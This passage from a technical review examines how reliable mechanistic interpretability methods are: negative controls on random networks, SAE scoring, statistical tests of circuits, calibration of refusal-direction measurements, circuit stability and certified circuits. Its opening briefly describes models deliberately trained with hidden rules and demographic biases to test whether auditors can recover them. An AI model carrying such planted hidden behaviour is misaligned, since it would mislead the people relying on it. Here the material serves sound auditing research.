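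Across the original Pando models, rules were easier to recover from more capable models with almost every tool. They were also easier to recover for an agent that saw only the ten decisions, which the model's general abilities can't affect. This happened because simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage to a model's general abilities when trained in. Once Wang, Bau and Wallace controlled for the rule's complexity, none of the correlations remained significant. Comparing each model with its own retrained version keeps the rule fixed, so differences in complexity can't affect the comparison.

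They recommend DPO over imitation, advise against mixing in chat data by default, and suggest averaging the trained weights with the original model's to undo some of the damage. Among the medical models they trained to have demographic biases, the more capable ones weren't always easier to interpret. The J-lens showed more words related to a racial bias in models with better medical accuracy (correlation +0.49) but fewer words related to a gender bias in models with better chat quality (−0.40).

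### From planted mechanisms to natural ones

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues tested how realistic their InterpBench networks were by training ordinary networks on the same tasks. They ran ACDC with a range of cutoffs, replaced the activations of the components it rejected with averages, and measured the remaining accuracy. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the ordinary networks' results were closer to those of InterpBench networks than to those of Tracr networks. This supports using InterpBench over Tracr, but the ordinary networks were also small and trained for a single task, so the comparison doesn't establish how closely either resembles a language model.

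InterpBench training also removes some of the difficulties of using patching on language models. If a network had a backup head like those in the IOI circuit, its output would stay the same when the main head's activation was swapped. The training loss would penalize this, because the corresponding swap would change the program's output. Networks that match the program after every swap should therefore contain little self-repair. Each network also performs only one task, so according to Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues it has too few features to show superposition.

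These circuits are planted using activation swaps, so the networks should be close to a best case for methods based on patching. A method that finds a planted circuit may still fail in GPT-2, where backups and shared directions interfere. Failure on a planted circuit is more informative than success, if the scoring is sound. Exact patching scored 0.28, but it also found some of the most faithful IOI circuits in GPT-2, which is a reason to check the scoring before concluding that the method failed.

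## Tests on random networks and other controls

A planted circuit is a positive control, a case in which the method should find something. If the method misses a planted circuit, finding nothing in GPT-2 doesn't show that there is nothing to find. A negative control is a case in which the method should find nothing, such as a network with random weights. If the method returns a convincing explanation anyway, a similar explanation of a trained model is weak evidence that the model learned the mechanism described. Researchers need both controls because a method could pass every positive control by always finding something, or every negative control by never finding anything.

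Some researchers include negative controls. Nadaf trained a second network on shuffled answers, and Szablewski and colleagues used a judge to score models for a trait the models lacked. Still, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of tests against random models, scrambled labels or shuffled weights among the field's potential pitfalls.

### Random weights and meaningless labels

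Both kinds of negative control are older than the logit lens. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) studied heat maps that highlight which pixels influenced an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones and found that some maps still looked plausible. If a map barely changes when the weights are randomized, it can't be showing much of what the network learned.

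In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the network unchanged but gave each word a random label, then trained a probe to predict the labels from the activations. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which label. If it predicts them almost as well as it predicts real parts of speech, its success on parts of speech may also come from memorization.

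### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, activity in parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. With a threshold of p < 0.05, about one test in 20 gives a positive result by chance when there is no real effect.

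*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), led by Maxime Méloux, calls an analysis a "dead salmon" if it returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The paper collects cases from saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction, and adds a small experiment. Méloux's team ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

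The team expects the correlations to disappear after a correction for multiple tests, as they would have for the salmon. The probe is a harder case because its result may not be due to chance. Even a random network produces different activations for different words, so a probe can use the activations from a word like "awful" although the network never learned the information they carry.

The team's remedy is to compare a trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. They apply the same method to $B$ random networks and compute

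$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach p < 0.05 if none of them matches or beats the trained one.

They tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The gap did grow in later layers.
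- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160M.** Here the team randomized the layers but kept the trained token embeddings. A probe for latitude and longitude explained about 45% of the variation from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. The last trained layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations.

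The location result shows that some findings pass the control and that the kind of randomization matters. Randomizing every weight tests whether training made any difference, while randomizing all but the embeddings tests whether the layers added anything to the information already in the embeddings. The team warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, since much of it comes from the tokens themselves.

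All three experiments used probes. For methods that intervene on a model, the paper relies on earlier results, including the perfect match that Sutter and colleagues achieved between an algorithm and untrained Pythia models. How to run the random-network control on ordinary activation patching is less clear. A random GPT-2 has no real preference for "Mary", so the clean and corrupted runs have nearly the same logit difference, and the recovery formula divides by a number close to zero. Any effect of a patch is also a real effect on that network's output. The control is more useful for testing what researchers build from the scores, such as a circuit or a match to an algorithm.

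### An explanation as a statistical estimate

Méloux's team calls the random-network test a low bar and proposes a broader change. They treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network, which researchers estimate from a limited sample of runs. To judge it, researchers choose a set of questions about the network, such as what it would output if a certain head had a certain value. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

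$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\big(q(\text{network}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

where $q$ is a question, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures how far this is from the network's real answer. Faithfulness is the special case in which researchers only check what happens when they remove everything outside the circuit.

The paper gives an example in which a preference for small circuits picks a wrong one. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher sets every node outside the proposed circuit to 0, the circuit containing only A reproduces the network perfectly, and so does the circuit containing only B. Each is smaller than the true circuit, which contains both nodes.

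Intervening on A and B separately shows which circuit is correct. When X is 0 and A is set to 1, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves the circuit with both. Activation patching can provide this evidence, because setting A to 1 while X is 0 amounts to swapping in A's value from another input. However, the team already knew which swap to try. In a large network, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that distinguish them is an open problem.

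They recommend that researchers report how much an explanation changes when they resample the data, compare it with random or partly trained networks, and report all the explanations that fit equally well instead of just one. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. They also concede that a researcher can still choose questions that favor a preferred explanation, and their framework only requires the researcher to disclose that choice. Many of the checks take little compute, and some need at most one extra run of the model, but repeating a compute-intensive circuit search on 20 random networks takes 20 times the compute.

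### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-network control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. SAEs often learn tens of thousands of features, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers have a language model describe each feature from passages that activate it. To score a description, they mark words in new passages and test whether a language model can use the description to tell which marks are correct.

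Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. For some versions, they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and either kept the trained embeddings or replaced them too. For others, they used Pythia's weights from before training. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and test descriptions of them.

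The scores for the trained and random models overlapped in Pythia-6.9B and differed more in the smallest models. In a further control, the trained model received a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. The scores then fell to near chance. The score can therefore detect a complete lack of consistent structure, but it can't show whether the structure comes from training or only from the words in the text.

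The three strongest examples for one feature from a fully random network contained "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described the feature as nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. The feature was probably responding to the token "Stark", but the description makes it sound like an abstract concept.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, while in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still fit their descriptions well. Averaging the description scores over all features hides this difference. The average score was also similar for much smaller SAEs on Pythia-1B, although they reconstructed the activations clearly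 worse.

Two earlier studies found the opposite. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that description scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues note that they also saw a larger gap between trained and random models when the models were small. They argue that language is easier for SAEs than chess, even when the model is untrained, because most words and the concepts behind them are rare, while a chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be. Their tests cover one model family, one text dataset and one model for writing descriptions.

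The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but the current title is closer to the evidence. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs find something of value in trained models. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing of value there.

### Testing whether a circuit is the circuit

Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomize the explanation. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, did this as part of a set of statistical tests for circuits. They began with three demanding tests of what an ideal circuit would do:

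- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
- **Independence.** Once the researchers remove the circuit, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- **Minimality.** Every connection should matter. To find out how much the score changes when a useless connection is lost, they add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its connections. A real connection that matters no more than this counts as unnecessary.

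They examined two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that other researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
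| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Tracr circuits are a positive control for the tests. The IOI result is consistent with the earlier report by Wang, Variengien and colleagues that their circuit leaves out parts of the model that help with the task.

A pass or a fail is less decisive than the table suggests. All three tests start from the assumption that the circuit is ideal, and the circuit fails only if the data contradict this, so a small sample makes passing easier. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit or the model scores higher, but ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 1% below the model on every prompt would therefore fail, even though most researchers would be very happy with it.

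Shi and colleagues also use a less strict test, which compares the proposed circuit with random circuits from the same model. The test assumes that the proposed circuit does not beat a chosen share of the random ones, such as 90%, unless there is evidence against this. Larger random circuits are harder to beat because they contain more of the model, so the difficulty depends on how the researcher draws them. Shi and colleagues conclude that the four published circuits are far from random selections of connections, although they fail most of the ideal tests. Removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits also had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

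These tests evaluate an explanation after someone has chosen it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) points out that these tests apply only to a fixed circuit. They don't measure whether the same discovery method would have produced a different circuit from another sample of prompts.

### Calibrating a measurement where it is used

A method can pass a control on one model, or at one token, and fail it elsewhere. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurements from one research program on how models refuse requests and represent morality. Each gave plausible numbers for the wrong reasons.

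Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the residual-stream direction associated with refusing in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lies inside a "moral subspace", a three-dimensional space spanned by directions computed from moral text. The test measured the fraction of the direction's length that falls inside the subspace, at the control token where the model is about to start its answer. Moral directions held out one at a time served as a positive control and scored between 0.40 and 0.47. The negative control used random directions with the same pattern of variation as the model's activations. The 95th percentile of their scores was 0.557, higher than the score of any held-out moral direction.

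Directions known to be moral were therefore indistinguishable from random ones at that token. Without this positive control, a low score for refusal would have looked like evidence that refusal is unrelated to the moral subspace.

The cause was that activations at that token vary in few dimensions. The participation ratio estimates how many from the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal axes:

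$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio is 4 for four equal variances and about 1 when a single variance dominates. At this token it was 14.7. A random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions typically has a fraction $\sqrt{3/d}$ of its length inside a three-dimensional subspace. For 14.7 dimensions that fraction is 0.45, so substantial overlap is expected by chance. At the tokens of the request itself the ratio was 40 or more, so the typical overlap would be 0.27 or less.

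The moral directions scored roughly average for random directions, which should typically score about 0.45. Reblitz-Richardson says they scored below the random ones, but compares them only with the top 5% of random directions. The proposed replacement, which compares the refusal direction directly with the direction for moral judgments, has a similar weakness. Reblitz-Richardson finds a cosine of 0.10 and interprets it as active separation, but the 95th percentile for random pairs is 0.41, which suggests that around a third of them would have a cosine that small.

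Another failure came from splitting the residual stream's component along the refusal direction into contributions from the token embedding, attention heads and MLPs. These contributions should sum to the total, but in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct they summed to 3.05 times the total because the calculation had skipped a normalization step. The OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 families normalize the output of each attention or MLP block before adding it to the stream, whereas most models add it directly.

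Suppose two heads produce 6 and 3 along the refusal direction, and the normalization divides their combined output by 3. The stream receives 3, but adding the raw outputs gives 9. For a given token, the normalization multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number, so one can apply the same factors to each head separately, which gives 2 and 1 here. This correction changed the ratio from 3.05 to 0.9999.

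The original check required the ratio to be at least 0.90, so 3.05 passed. The revised check requires a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10. The error also changed which components looked important, because the factors differ between layers. Correcting it raised the MLPs' share of the total from 0.23 to 0.384. Anyone who applies the logit lens to individual heads in such a model risks the same mistake. Activation patching avoids it because the model performs its own normalization during the patched run.

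The other four failures were:

- In Llama-3.1, one coordinate held 32% of the variance and seemed to threaten every measurement, but it had no such effect at the token where the model decides whether to refuse.
- In Qwen2.5-7B, one coordinate held 59% of the variance, so random directions nearly all pointed the same way. Their 95th percentile reached 0.92, which left almost no room for a real effect to stand out.
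- GPT-OSS-20B seemed able to change its mind only toward refusing. Text inserted into its reasoning turned 7 of 7 harmless requests into refusals, but 0 of 7 harmful ones into compliance. The harmful requests had started at the refusal ceiling, and a stronger set of insertions later turned 6 of 10.
- Patching at layer 16 made Llama look much more prone than OLMo to change in one direction only. Llama had already committed to its answer by then. At layer 12, the difference between the models shrank from 1.03 to 0.26.

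The paper covers one author's work in one research program, and each failure appeared in only one or two of the four models. It includes only errors that someone caught, so it gives no estimate of how many the checks miss. One of these errors was published in an earlier paper by Reblitz-Richardson, which reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones. The ratio fell to about 2 after a correction for the size of the activations. The error was found in a fresh rereading of the published results, and Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim that the calibration checks would have caught it.

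## Whether results survive new data and other reasonable settings

Controls can catch a method that finds a mechanism where there is none. But even a real effect can depend on how a researcher measures it, and a patching study involves many choices with no agreed standard. Two careful researchers could both study IOI in GPT-2 small and make a different choice in every row of this table.

| Choice | Common options |
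| --- | --- |
| Prompts | Which templates and names, and how many examples |
| Corruption | Random noise, a similar word, or unrelated words |
| Where to corrupt | The second "John", or both names in the opening clause |
| What to insert when removing a component | Zeros, an average activation, or the activation from another prompt |
| Metric | Probability of the right answer, logit difference, or KL divergence from the original output |
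| Unit | A head, a layer, several neighbouring layers, or a single connection |
| Threshold | How large an effect must be for a component to join the circuit |

Some of these choices change the question, so different results needn't contradict each other. But it is a problem when someone reports the result of one combination of choices as "the circuit" for a behaviour.

### Noise, swapped words and the metric

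In 2023, Zhang and Nanda published what they believed was the first systematic study of these choices. They compared two ways to corrupt a prompt: adding random noise to the key word, as Meng and colleagues did, and replacing it with a similar word, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". They tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time.

With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, much like the one that led Meng and colleagues to propose that middle-layer MLPs store facts. With swapped words, the peak barely stood out. Over a range of window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

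Restoring several layers together also made the peak higher. Zhang and Nanda found that the joint effect at its peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as large as the sum of the effects from restoring one layer at a time. They don't call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping words gave a sharper peak than adding noise. But the evidence for a storage site in the middle layers is weaker if it depends on one kind of corruption.

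Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments suggest why noise behaves differently. On ordinary prompts, the Name Mover Heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When "Mary" replaces the second "John", the heads behave the same way with the names' roles reversed. With noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the Name Movers. The logit difference recovered fully in the swapped prompt (1.04) but only about halfway in the noisy one (0.49). Noise therefore seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the information about which name is repeated.

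The choice of metric matters because a probability can't go below zero. GPT-2 small has two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the right name. After the swap, the model gives "Mary" a probability of only 0.03 on average, so no patch can lower that average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant −0.027 or lower. One head's effect was −0.022, so it went undetected. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference, which has no such floor.

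Which part of the prompt the researcher corrupts can determine whether activation patching detects the most important attention heads. Most of the Name Mover heads go undetected when only the second "John" is changed, but almost every technique found all three when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the two names in the opening clause. They recommend corrupting prompts by swapping words, measuring the effect with the logit difference, and trying more than one place to corrupt. This is good advice, but it leaves most of the choices in the table unsettled.

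### Scores for a finished circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argued in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that faithfulness scores are sensitive to similar choices. According to Mahale's summary in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), they found that seemingly minor changes in how researchers switch off the parts of the model outside the circuit can greatly change the score, so it reflects the researcher's methods as well as the circuit.

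In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for example, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC, the method that removes connections one at a time, to find circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models. The prompt is a string of unrelated words in which an earlier sequence starts to repeat, like A B C D … A B C, and the model should continue with D.

If ACDC selects two of a head's 100 outgoing connections for the circuit, a strict test keeps only those two. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most studies instead keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, in this case all 100. For one set of connections in the largest model, the looser test raised accuracy by 85 percentage points.

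The circuits' accuracy also depended on what replaced the removed activations. With activations from another prompt, average accuracy ranged from 42% to 96% depending on the model. With average activations, it ranged from 14% to 68%, and with zeros, accuracy in the three largest models fell to near chance. A claim that a circuit is "90% faithful" is therefore incomplete unless it states which replacement was used.

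### Resampling the prompts

Even with the same settings, the circuit researchers find depends on which prompts they use. Méloux and colleagues measured this dependence in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, starting with the effects of single connections on single prompts.

Exact patching in GPT-2 small gave effects that varied considerably between prompts. For a typical connection, the standard deviation was about half the mean, so if the average effect is 0.10, effects of 0.05 and 0.15 are unremarkable. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Some of the variation in EAP scores therefore reflects real differences in how much a connection matters on each prompt, and some comes from estimation error.

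To build a circuit, researchers average each connection's score over a dataset and keep the connections that score above a cutoff. A small difference in average score can therefore change the circuit. If the cutoff is 0.100, a connection that averages 0.101 in one sample and 0.099 in another is included only for the first sample.

Méloux and colleagues tested how changing the data affects whole circuits. They made 100 bootstrap datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and reran the circuit search on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. They used three tasks, IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are"), and three models, GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number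 of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| How the data changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

If two circuits of 100 connections share 72, their Jaccard index is 72/128, or about 0.56. So resampling the prompts typically replaces more than a quarter of a circuit's connections, even with the same model, task and settings. All three averages are below 0.8, which Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

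They interpret the higher values for new datasets and paraphrases as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise. But if datasets are the same size, averages over two fresh samples should differ about as much as averages over two bootstrap samples of one dataset. The gap between 0.561 and 0.790 probably has some other cause, such as a difference in dataset size. The paraphrase row isn't fully comparable either, because it leaves out subject-verb agreement, on which the circuits had some of their highest errors.

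The bootstrap circuits had an average circuit error of 44%, meaning that their answers differed from the full model's on 44% of prompts. This makes the instability harder to interpret, because circuits that fail to reproduce the behaviour may be unstable only because the search never found the mechanism. In that case, the result is weak evidence about the stability of circuits that work.

The problem is clearest in their comparison of seven search settings on the instruction-tuned Llama. Its IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. The Greater-Than circuits did better. Two settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet their errors were almost identical, at 19% and 20%.

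The Llama circuits also varied more between samples than those from GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference. Méloux and colleagues conclude that reliable circuits are harder to find in more capable models. This is a reasonable worry, but the comparison is weak evidence of a trend because it covers only two base models, which differ in architecture and training as well as size.

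They tested only EAP and its variants. They also counted every connection equally, so the Jaccard index could be low even if a core set of connections stayed the same and only the others changed. Instability also doesn't prove that several explanations are equally valid, since some of it might disappear with more data or better estimates.

### 15,840 combinations of settings

Mahale varied the settings and the data together to test whether the conclusion, as stated in words, would still hold. The motivation is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst, using the same tool on the same model, would have written an incompatible one.

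Mahale studied IOI in GPT-2 small, combining seven kinds of choice: the search objective, what to insert, the corruption, the metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed that selects them. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about where the behaviour happens (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it spreads (sparse, moderate or distributed).

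Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit and therefore a claim. The table shows how often the claims from two different combinations disagreed.

| What Mahale held fixed | Pairs of claims that differ |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| What to insert | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the claim | 27.1% |

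The most common claim (41.1%) was that the behaviour is distributed and mostly in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) was that it is sparse and mostly in late layers. Agreeing on a metric would reduce conflicts between results more than agreeing on any other single setting, but most pairs of results would still conflict.

The circuits overlap so little mostly because they differ in how much of the model each combination of settings kept. They ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and most were at or near those extremes. Mahale reports a median Jaccard index of only 0.04 between pairs of circuits, but a 10-connection circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-connection one has an index of 0.001. Nearly a quarter of the pairs combine a 10-connection circuit with one of at least 5,000.

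The 27.1% figure avoids this problem, but it averages very different cases. About 89% of the pairs behind it are either two circuits of 10 connections or two of 10,000. In a closely related breakdown, which keeps the size label in the claim, pairs of the smallest circuits gave different claims 45% of the time. Pairs of the largest always gave the same claim because they contain so much of the network. For circuits of 10 to 2,000 connections, the rate of disagreement was between 34% and 58%, which is a better guide to how often two analysts with reasonably small circuits could expect to disagree.

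Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random ones of the same size. With size fixed, claims differed in 27.5% of pairs of discovered circuits and 42.3% of pairs of random circuits, so the search does better than random selection. This advantage holds for circuits of up to 200 connections. From 500 to 2,000 connections, claims from the random circuits differed less often, because a random selection that large involves nearly every component and almost always leads to the same claim.

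It is unclear how far the headline figure applies elsewhere, because it comes from one author, one model and one task. A planned repetition on Pythia-160M had not been run when the paper appeared. The size threshold also eliminated 52.3% of the combinations. It removed 78% of those that used sufficiency (how well the circuit performs alone) but almost none of those that used comprehensiveness (how much removing the circuit hurts performance). Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for about half of the remaining claims, up from a quarter in the original design.

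A circuit can do well on comprehensiveness even if it can't perform the task by itself, which may explain why so many tiny circuits survived. The smallest ones, a third of the total, were right on about 51% of prompts, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. An analyst who noticed this would probably not have reported them, even though each setting is reasonable on its own.

### Whether different circuits do the same thing

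Some of this instability may be harmless. If a model has several routes to the same answer, a search could keep different routes in different runs. The resulting circuits would look different but rely on the same computation.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with their copying task. They sorted words into four groups by how often they appear in Pythia's training data and added a fifth group that mixed them. They extracted three circuits per group from each model, drawing new words each time, and tested every circuit on the data from the other extractions in its group.

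| Model | Jaccard index within a group | Accuracy on another extraction's data, relative to its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 1.017 |

In the largest model, two circuits of 100 connections would share about 56, yet each worked just as well on the other's data. Circuits from different word groups overlapped slightly less, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the model handles rare and common words differently. They took the connections common to all five groups and added those unique to one group. In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections were useful, but not specific to that group's words. They raised accuracy by 0.756 on those words and by 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random connections raised it by only 0.010.

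For models above 70M parameters, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. As a positive control, the researchers trained six small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. The same tests detected this difference.

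Mahale replies that the IOI circuits are not interchangeable. Two of them were right about equally often, and they were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. That is barely more agreement than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Two circuits that give random answers will have a kappa near zero whatever their mechanisms, and many of the circuits were close to random. Also, because the seed selects the prompts, comparing circuits with different seeds is meaningful only if Mahale tested them on the same prompts.

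The copying circuits might do little better by the same standard. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits from the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. But average accuracy among these models ranged from 88% to 96%, and two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 79% of examples if each were 88% accurate and on 92% if each were 96% accurate. The evidence for a common computation is therefore the connections the circuits share and how well the unshared ones substitute for one another, rather than agreement on individual examples.

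That case is fairly strong for copying, but nobody has made it for IOI across Mahale's settings, where many of the circuits work too poorly for the question to arise. Even where the objection is right, it doesn't justify a claim about where the behaviour happens. If a circuit in the early layers and one in the late layers perform equally well, neither gives much reason to favour one location over the other.

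### Certified circuits

One remedy is to keep only the parts of a circuit that turn up again and again. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over their three extractions raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, develop the idea into a method with a mathematical guarantee:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability $p$.
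2. Run any circuit search on what is left.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component enters the circuit.
4. Keep a component if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.9, reject it if it is reliably absent as often as that, and otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out.

The guarantee covers up to $r$ changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example:

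$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

A changed example can affect a run only if it is not deleted. A run deletes all $r$ changed examples with probability $p^r$, so a component's share of the votes can shift by at most $1 - p^r$. On IOI, Anani and colleagues used $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.9$, which gives $r = 9$. Changing nine examples can shift a vote share by at most 0.37, so a component that started above 0.9 still has at least 0.53.

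That is a majority, but well short of the 0.9 needed for certification. Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays exactly the same after any $r$ changes, but they prove only that each certified component would keep its majority. The guarantee is still useful, but a component could keep its majority and drop out of the certified circuit on the changed dataset.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. On ResNet-101, the method raised the accuracy of circuits for recognizing object classes from 83% to 95% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, while making them about half the size. The circuits were also nearly the same across random seeds, with an average overlap of 0.973. However, each circuit's accuracy is measured only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. On one set of difficult photographs,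 the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full model only 7%, so the circuits are very unlikely to describe the model faithfully.

The language tests used GPT-2 small on IOI, a harder version of IOI, and Greater-Than. On ordinary IOI prompts, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the model's connections, whereas the standard method needed 30%. The certified circuit still has about 4,200 connections, too many for a person to follow one by one.

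The guarantees on the other two tasks look much stronger, covering 42 to 59 changes to a dataset of 100 prompts. But Anani and colleagues got them by deleting each prompt with probability 0.99, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none in about 37% of runs. Because a component needs more than 85% of the votes, these results depend on what the program does with an empty dataset. Anani and colleagues also used only image models to test whether circuits stay the same across seeds and when rediscovered on a different kind of data.

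The guarantee doesn't cover the choice of metric, corruption or what the researcher inserts. In Mahale's study, changing the seed that selects the prompts accounted for almost none of the disagreement between claims, while changing the metric accounted for more than any other setting. Two researchers who use different metrics could therefore each certify a circuit and still disagree about where the behaviour happens.

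## Whether results carry over to other models and to changing behaviour

Even if an analysis gives the same answer under every reasonable setting, it describes only the model analyzed. Much of the work on circuits uses GPT-2 small, but people usually want to know about language models in general, or to change what a model does. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three steering methods change behaviour across different models. These methods change a model's activations or output scores as it runs, without retraining it. One builds on the logit lens and two build on activation patching. The original studies had used only a few models, while this one used up to 36, from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

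### Contrasting two layers to get the facts right

The method based on the logit lens is DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers". Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, started from the idea that factual knowledge enters a model's prediction mainly in the later layers. Asked for the capital of Washington State, a model may favour "Seattle" from early on because it is a plausible city, while "Olympia" gains ground only near the end. DoLa therefore scores each word by how much its probability has grown between an earlier layer and the last one:

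$$\hat{p}(x) = \text{softmax}\left(\log \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}\right)$$

Here $q_N(x)$ is the model's final probability for token $x$, and $q_M(x)$ is its logit lens probability at layer $M$. For each new token, DoLa sets $M$ to the candidate layer whose prediction differs most from the final prediction.

Suppose the final probabilities are 0.50 for "Seattle" and 0.30 for "Olympia", and the earlier layer gives them 0.40 and 0.02. The ratios are 1.25 and 15, so "Olympia" is chosen, although the model would normally have output "Seattle". Ratios are unstable for very unlikely words, since a word that rises from one in ten million to one in ten thousand has a ratio of 1,000. DoLa therefore rules out any token whose final probability is less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the top token's, and Chuang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1.

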